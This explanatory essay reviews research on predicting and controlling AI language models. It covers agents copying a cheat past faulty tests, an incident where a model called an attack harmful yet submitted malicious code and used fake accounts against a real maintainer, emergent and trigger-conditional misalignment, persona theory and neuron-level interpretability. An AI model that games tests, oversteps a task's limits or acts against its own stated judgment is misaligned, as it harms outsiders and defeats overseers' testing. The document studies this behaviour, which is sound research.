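Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among the other agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem reached 30 percent. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Assuming the agents were independent, the 3/n rule puts the cheating rate on that problem below about 0.1 percent. Using that figure to predict cheating on the first problem would have given a rate 300 times too low, though the two problems had the same rules and the same kind of faulty test.

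These experiments cover only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often a first cheat would occur in ordinary work. Models also varied greatly. After a cheat was accepted, GPT-4.1's cheating rose from 9 to 86 percent, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

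### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

A tester could ask a model what it would do, or whether an action is acceptable. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why the answer may be a poor guide to the model's behavior. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests were deliberately permissive, with internet access and without some safety filters.

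Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

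In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case without connecting the model to the internet. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words, such as "persona", which referred to the maintainer. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs, they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another model made up the outside world's responses. In others, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the attack.

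With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they had called the attack harmful, while the sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

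The size of this gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons. In 90 percent of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, though many human programmers keep such a file. Its bad reasons always supported the conclusion that would let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to the details of that training.

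To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also created 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each two to five times on eight models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
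| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the reasons in their outputs suggest different forecasts. If someone removed the practical obstacles, GPT-5.5 might start attacking, while Opus 5.5's behavior would be less likely to change. Opus 5.5's 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises, so for predicting its behavior on a new exercise, the sample size is effectively closer to 100. The 3/n rule then puts the upper limit on its attack rate closer to 3 percent than to the 1 percent that 300 independent runs would give.

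Opus 5.5 may also have behaved well because it recognized the test. The newer Claude models wrote about being in a test of their behavior much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been less careful in the test than it would have been with a real target. In 89 percent of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

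The investigation covers only hacking exercises, so it can't establish how often models would attack outsiders in other work. It also relies heavily on the reasons the models wrote down, which may not be what caused their actions. Reassuring results don't transfer easily between kinds of work either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had found no confirmed sabotage by four earlier models tested as coding assistants in an AI lab, but that was no basis for predicting what Mythos 5 would do in a hacking exercise.

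### Does it help that people know people?

If models learned their behavior from human text, they may behave in human ways. That would make them easier to predict, because people have a lifetime of practice at predicting one another. People have no such experience with a system that learned everything by trial and error in a simulated world.

Vaid's results give this view some support. Research has found that people are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. This led to the prediction that approval would spread cheating among the agents, and they did copy an accepted cheat more often than a rejected one. Motivated reasoning is also common in people, and a tester who knew nothing about people might never have thought to look for either behavior.

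But knowing how people behave wasn't enough to predict how strong the effects would be. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both learned from human text, yet one almost always copied the accepted cheat and the other never did. Encouragement from the cheater made no difference in Vaid's experiments (53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 without it), though we would expect it to sway at least some people. The copying can also be explained without human psychology, because the cheat was the only code in view that passed.

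Judging a model the way we judge people can also mislead. If a colleague agrees that an attack would harm a stranger, we usually assume they won't carry it out. People do break their word, but rarely in every one of 25 trials. GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than the real people it competed with, so sounding human isn't good evidence of being predictable either. Post-training can also change a model in ways with no obvious human parallel, as when training on a narrow task affects its behavior in unrelated ones.

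A team of agents may also be less varied than a team of people. A bad idea is likely to meet resistance in an office of 256 people because some of them will be unusually stubborn or suspicious. But if the team is 256 copies of one model, an argument or example that misleads one copy has a good chance of misleading the others.

Human experience should be the most reliable guide to a model's behavior where the training text shows many people in similar situations, such as an argument with a customer or a choice between two gambles. It is less reliable for an agent that reads a summary of its own forgotten work, or that works alongside hundreds of copies of itself, because no person has been in that position. In these cases, researchers can use what people know about one another to come up with good tests, but they still have to run them.

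## How can a system be controlled if it was copied and not designed?

A programmer who understands a payroll program can change its tax rate and know that everyone's holiday allowance will stay the same. The program stores the rate in one place, and the programmer can read the few other parts that use it. Someone who runs the program in an emulator without reading it can also find the rate and change it, but they have to watch for side effects, some of which may not appear until the end of the tax year. Intel's Copy Exactly rules limited the same risk by requiring tests before any change.

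Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron in a neural network performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behavior they see. This makes it hard to diagnose and fix faults, or to certify that a model is safe.

A part that somebody designed is easier to change. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a formula instead of training to build a block of neurons that stores a list of facts. They know how the block stores each fact because they wrote the formula, and they can edit a fact without retraining. Nobody has such a formula for a whole language model, so developers have to influence it less directly, starting with the text it learns from.

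### Choosing what to copy

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, from stories about murderous computers to research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. If a network learns from this text how an AI behaves, the warnings could help produce the behavior they describe.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model got ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed most documents about AI or hostile nonhuman minds, roughly 9 percent of the total. For the third, they added invented documents in which an AI faces an important choice and behaves badly. For the fourth, they added similar documents in which the AI behaves well. The invented documents, which included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, made up about 1 percent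 of the training text.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about them.

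| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. One likely reason is that the AI in the good examples often considers the harmful option and rejects it, while the model with the bad examples removed was trained on almost no text about an AI facing that choice.

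Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them. All four models went through the same post-training, and the researchers then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. Examples of well-behaved AI also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, so a developer could try this without restarting pretraining. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

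In one unexpected result, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI chose fewer misaligned answers after post-training than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behavior the network has already learned to recognize, but they haven't established this. Developers can choose the text, but they can't yet be sure how it will affect the model's behavior.

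The experiment also measured answers, not actions. Claude Mythos 5 called an attack harmful and then carried it out, so a fall in bad answers from 45 to 9 percent may not mean an equal fall in bad behavior. The models in the experiment were small, and the researchers could do only one training run of each kind.

### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the finished assistant is still one of the many characters, or personas, that the network learned to simulate in pretraining. Post-training selects and refines this character, and the character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves.

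If they are right, a training example does more than teach one reply. It is also evidence about what kind of character would give that reply. In the strongest version of this idea, which Marks and colleagues think goes too far, training works like updating a probability. If c is a character, x a request and y the reply in the example, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c).

Suppose the network starts with a 99 percent probability that the assistant is an honest programmer and a 1 percent probability that it is a malicious one. An honest programmer leaves a security hole in 2 percent of programs, and a malicious one in 50 percent. After one example with a hole, the probability of malice rises to 20 percent, and after two, to 86 percent. But if the user had asked for a program with a hole, perhaps for a class on security, both kinds of programmer would write one, and the probabilities would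 barely change.

This helps developers guess what else training will change. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep some instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it has no instructions, or to say that it can't discuss them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

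Some of the evidence comes from odd behavior that nobody would have trained for. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips." No developer rewards a model for wanting to make paperclips, but that goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeovers. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

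Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers found a pattern of activity that separates assistant-like characters from others. The same pattern existed before post-training, when it marked helpful, professional people. Another comparison found that fewer than 1 percent of the features researchers could identify were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to recognize, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

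A coin-toss experiment gave further evidence against the theory. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to set a pleasant math problem if a coin lands heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They asked the model to continue the user's message, not answer it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before post-training, the network usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances in tests like this, so the assistant's preferences had affected text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

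Marks and colleagues describe several possible explanations for this. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and uses the assistant as a mask. People who hold this view often call the network a shoggoth, after a fictional monster. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own, and the character's traits have leaked into other text. Another character might also be playing the assistant, or the assistant might be a character in a story that the network predicts will end badly.

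A network between the extremes has learned a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a company trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the product misleads users even though no character is lying, so a researcher looking for signs of lying might find none.

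If the operating-system view is right, making the product safe mostly means getting the character right. On the other views, a developer could get the character right and still be surprised by how the product behaves. Marks and colleagues say they don't know which view is correct. Even getting the character right is hard, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the company's attempts to do so "more of an art than a science."

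### A narrow change with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which users asked for code and got code with security holes, with no warning. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the original model gave almost no misaligned answers, while about 20 percent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned. It praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and gave bored users dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

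They found it by accident. An engineer who adds a fault to one part of a designed program doesn't expect it to make every other part harmful.

The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it, then tested eight kinds of bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. If r is how often a model behaved badly before the training and r′ how often it did afterward, their measure is

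Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that goes from deceiving half the time to three quarters of the time scores 0.5, because its rate of deception rose by half of the maximum possible increase. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviors, the models' scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may just be mistakes. The training method left much of Qwen's network unchanged because of the model's unusual design.

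The usual test can also miss the effect. Across the eight models, the insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but it made the models more discriminatory, with a score of 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior. Someone who checked only the original questions could wrongly conclude that two models had the same problem, or that a model had none.

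### Why does it spread?

According to the persona selection model, training an assistant to secretly put security holes in other people's programs makes it more like a malicious person, because someone who does that is probably malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) supports this explanation. The OpenAI researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that could steer it toward misalignment. In pretraining text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

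*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation treats the model too much like a person. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how close each of 822 questions was to the harmful training data, using the network's internal activity before it was trained on that data. After the training, another model scored how evil the network's answers were, and they averaged the scores over small groups of questions at similar distances. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, so answers tended to be worse when the questions were closer to the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity before the harmful training could predict which questions would get bad answers.

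When Li and colleagues instructed models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08. They conclude that harmful training doesn't switch a model to a generally evil persona. But the correlation varied widely among the four models, and for Olmo it was nearly the same with the instruction (−0.66) as with the training (−0.65). The persona explanation also doesn't require a character to be equally malicious in every situation. Training might strengthen the malicious character most in situations like those in the training data, which would produce the pattern Li and colleagues found.

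Their other experiments offer less hope for a general cure. When they rewrote the same harmful content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. They also tried to repair an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice by removing the pattern of activity most associated with its misalignment, which cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. But when they instead removed the corresponding pattern found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code, the medical model's misaligned answers rose to 15.3 percent.

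Adding one or two random tokens to the end of one of Betley's questions could also change the average evil score by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance from the training data didn't predict which additions would have this effect. A more elaborate measure that Li and colleagues fitted to the models' scores predicted this better, but still imperfectly.

### Do the remedies work?

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to rewrite the training prompts so that the user asks for the bad behavior. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. Developers can also mix the harmful examples with many harmless ones, or train the model on good behavior afterward.

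All three remedies can look more successful than they are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that treated models could pass the standard tests and still give broadly misaligned answers when the prompt contained a trigger, which can be hard to predict. The remedies lowered the overall rate of misaligned answers, but a developer who relied on the standard tests would think the problem was gone. Tice and colleagues report that adding stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining didn't prevent emergent misalignment either.

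Some results on how easily models recover are also unreliable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could push a model into misalignment and back repeatedly. They concluded that the effect is more brittle than earlier work suggested. This is better than a permanent change, but a repair that depends on the length of the examples is of little use to a developer.

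### Working out the design afterward

Another approach is to study the finished network until somebody understands it well enough to change it safely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters recalls that interpretability researchers originally hoped to reverse-engineer networks, much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code, and to anticipate problems that nobody had yet seen.

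For years, individual neurons in neural networks seemed too confusing to study. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, so they trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead.

Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the original examples of neurons that seemed to mix several jobs, now thinks that interpretation was a mistake. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent aren't yet understood. Much of what looked like a mixture seems to be a neuron extending its job. For example, one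 neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself," which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the network's output as well as what makes it active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer. It adds the name John in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons were related to the fact.

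It also helps that much of the activity has little effect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the main blocks of another open model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the test was easier because the comparison passages were random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the model can rule out most of them without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah.

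### What a parts list leaves out

Knowing what the neurons do is progress and already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Single neurons could steer a model about as well as methods that need training, and they detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods seemed to have hidden the information without removing it, which a test of the models' answers could easily miss.

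But a list of parts is not a design, and one difficulty is the number of parts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. A researcher with perfect descriptions of 99.9 percent of those 286,000 neurons would still be wrong about 286 of them at every token.

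A designer also knows why each part is there and which other parts rely on it. The descriptions of neurons cover only what each neuron does on text that researchers have tried. A neuron may also do other things, and its description doesn't show what the other neurons will do if someone changes it and then trains the network further. Li and colleagues had a pattern of activity that was clearly tied to one model's misalignment, but removing it from another model made things worse.

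Researchers also have no specification to compare an AI model's parts with. When Michael Steil explained the 6502 from its circuit, people already agreed on what a processor should do, but researchers who find a neuron that detects flattery still have to decide whether the assistant needs it. The neuron might make the assistant flatter people, or help it notice when a salesman is flattering them.

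### Would a copied person be safer?

People who favored brain emulation argued that developers could control a copy without understanding how it worked. A faithful copy of a person would have that person's motives, so nobody would need to program human values into it. The developers could choose to scan someone with a long record of kindness and good judgment, and others could predict the copy's behavior much as they predict a colleague's.

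Even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave badly. Decent people sometimes do when they gain power or lose touch with everyone they know, and both may happen to a copy that runs a thousand times faster than its friends. Its owner might also alter it, for instance to make it work longer hours, without knowing what else would change.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that long before researchers could emulate a whole brain, they might learn enough about parts of it to build what he called neuromorphic AI, which would use some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Such a system might be very capable but have neither a person's motives nor a design that its builders understood. Bostrom thought this could be more dangerous than AI that engineers had designed from the start, so researchers who pursued emulation because it seemed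 safest could end up building this more dangerous kind first. He added that a successful emulation might only postpone the problem, because the emulations or their owners could go on to build other kinds of AI.

Bostrom described copying how brains work, while pretrained models copy what people wrote, but these partial copies still have some of the advantages of a human source. The network learns what kindness and dishonesty look like, so developers can train it to play an honest character without first defining honesty. Emergent misalignment also follows a human pattern, since people who sabotage programs are more likely than others to wish people harm. A system that had learned to write code entirely by trial and error would have no basis for connecting the two.

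But a network that can imitate an honest person can also imitate a dishonest one, because both appear in its training text. The older argument relied on copying the motives of one well-chosen person, whereas pretraining copies the behavior of millions. Developers then have to choose among characters using methods they only partly understand. A stray word at the end of a question can make some models recommend violence, which would not happen with an ordinary person. Today's models therefore have motives that fit Bostrom's description of a partial copy better than the hoped-for digital person.

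Rewarding a model for results probably strengthens his argument, because it reinforces whatever works, whether or not a person would do it. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training could teach language models to pursue goals without drawing on a human character.

Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. This is their impression from working with the models every day, and they acknowledge that it could change. A better test would be to save copies of one model at several stages of reward training and ask people to predict each copy's behavior from its apparent character. If the predictions get worse at later stages, the training is making the model less like its human source faster than its apparent character shows.
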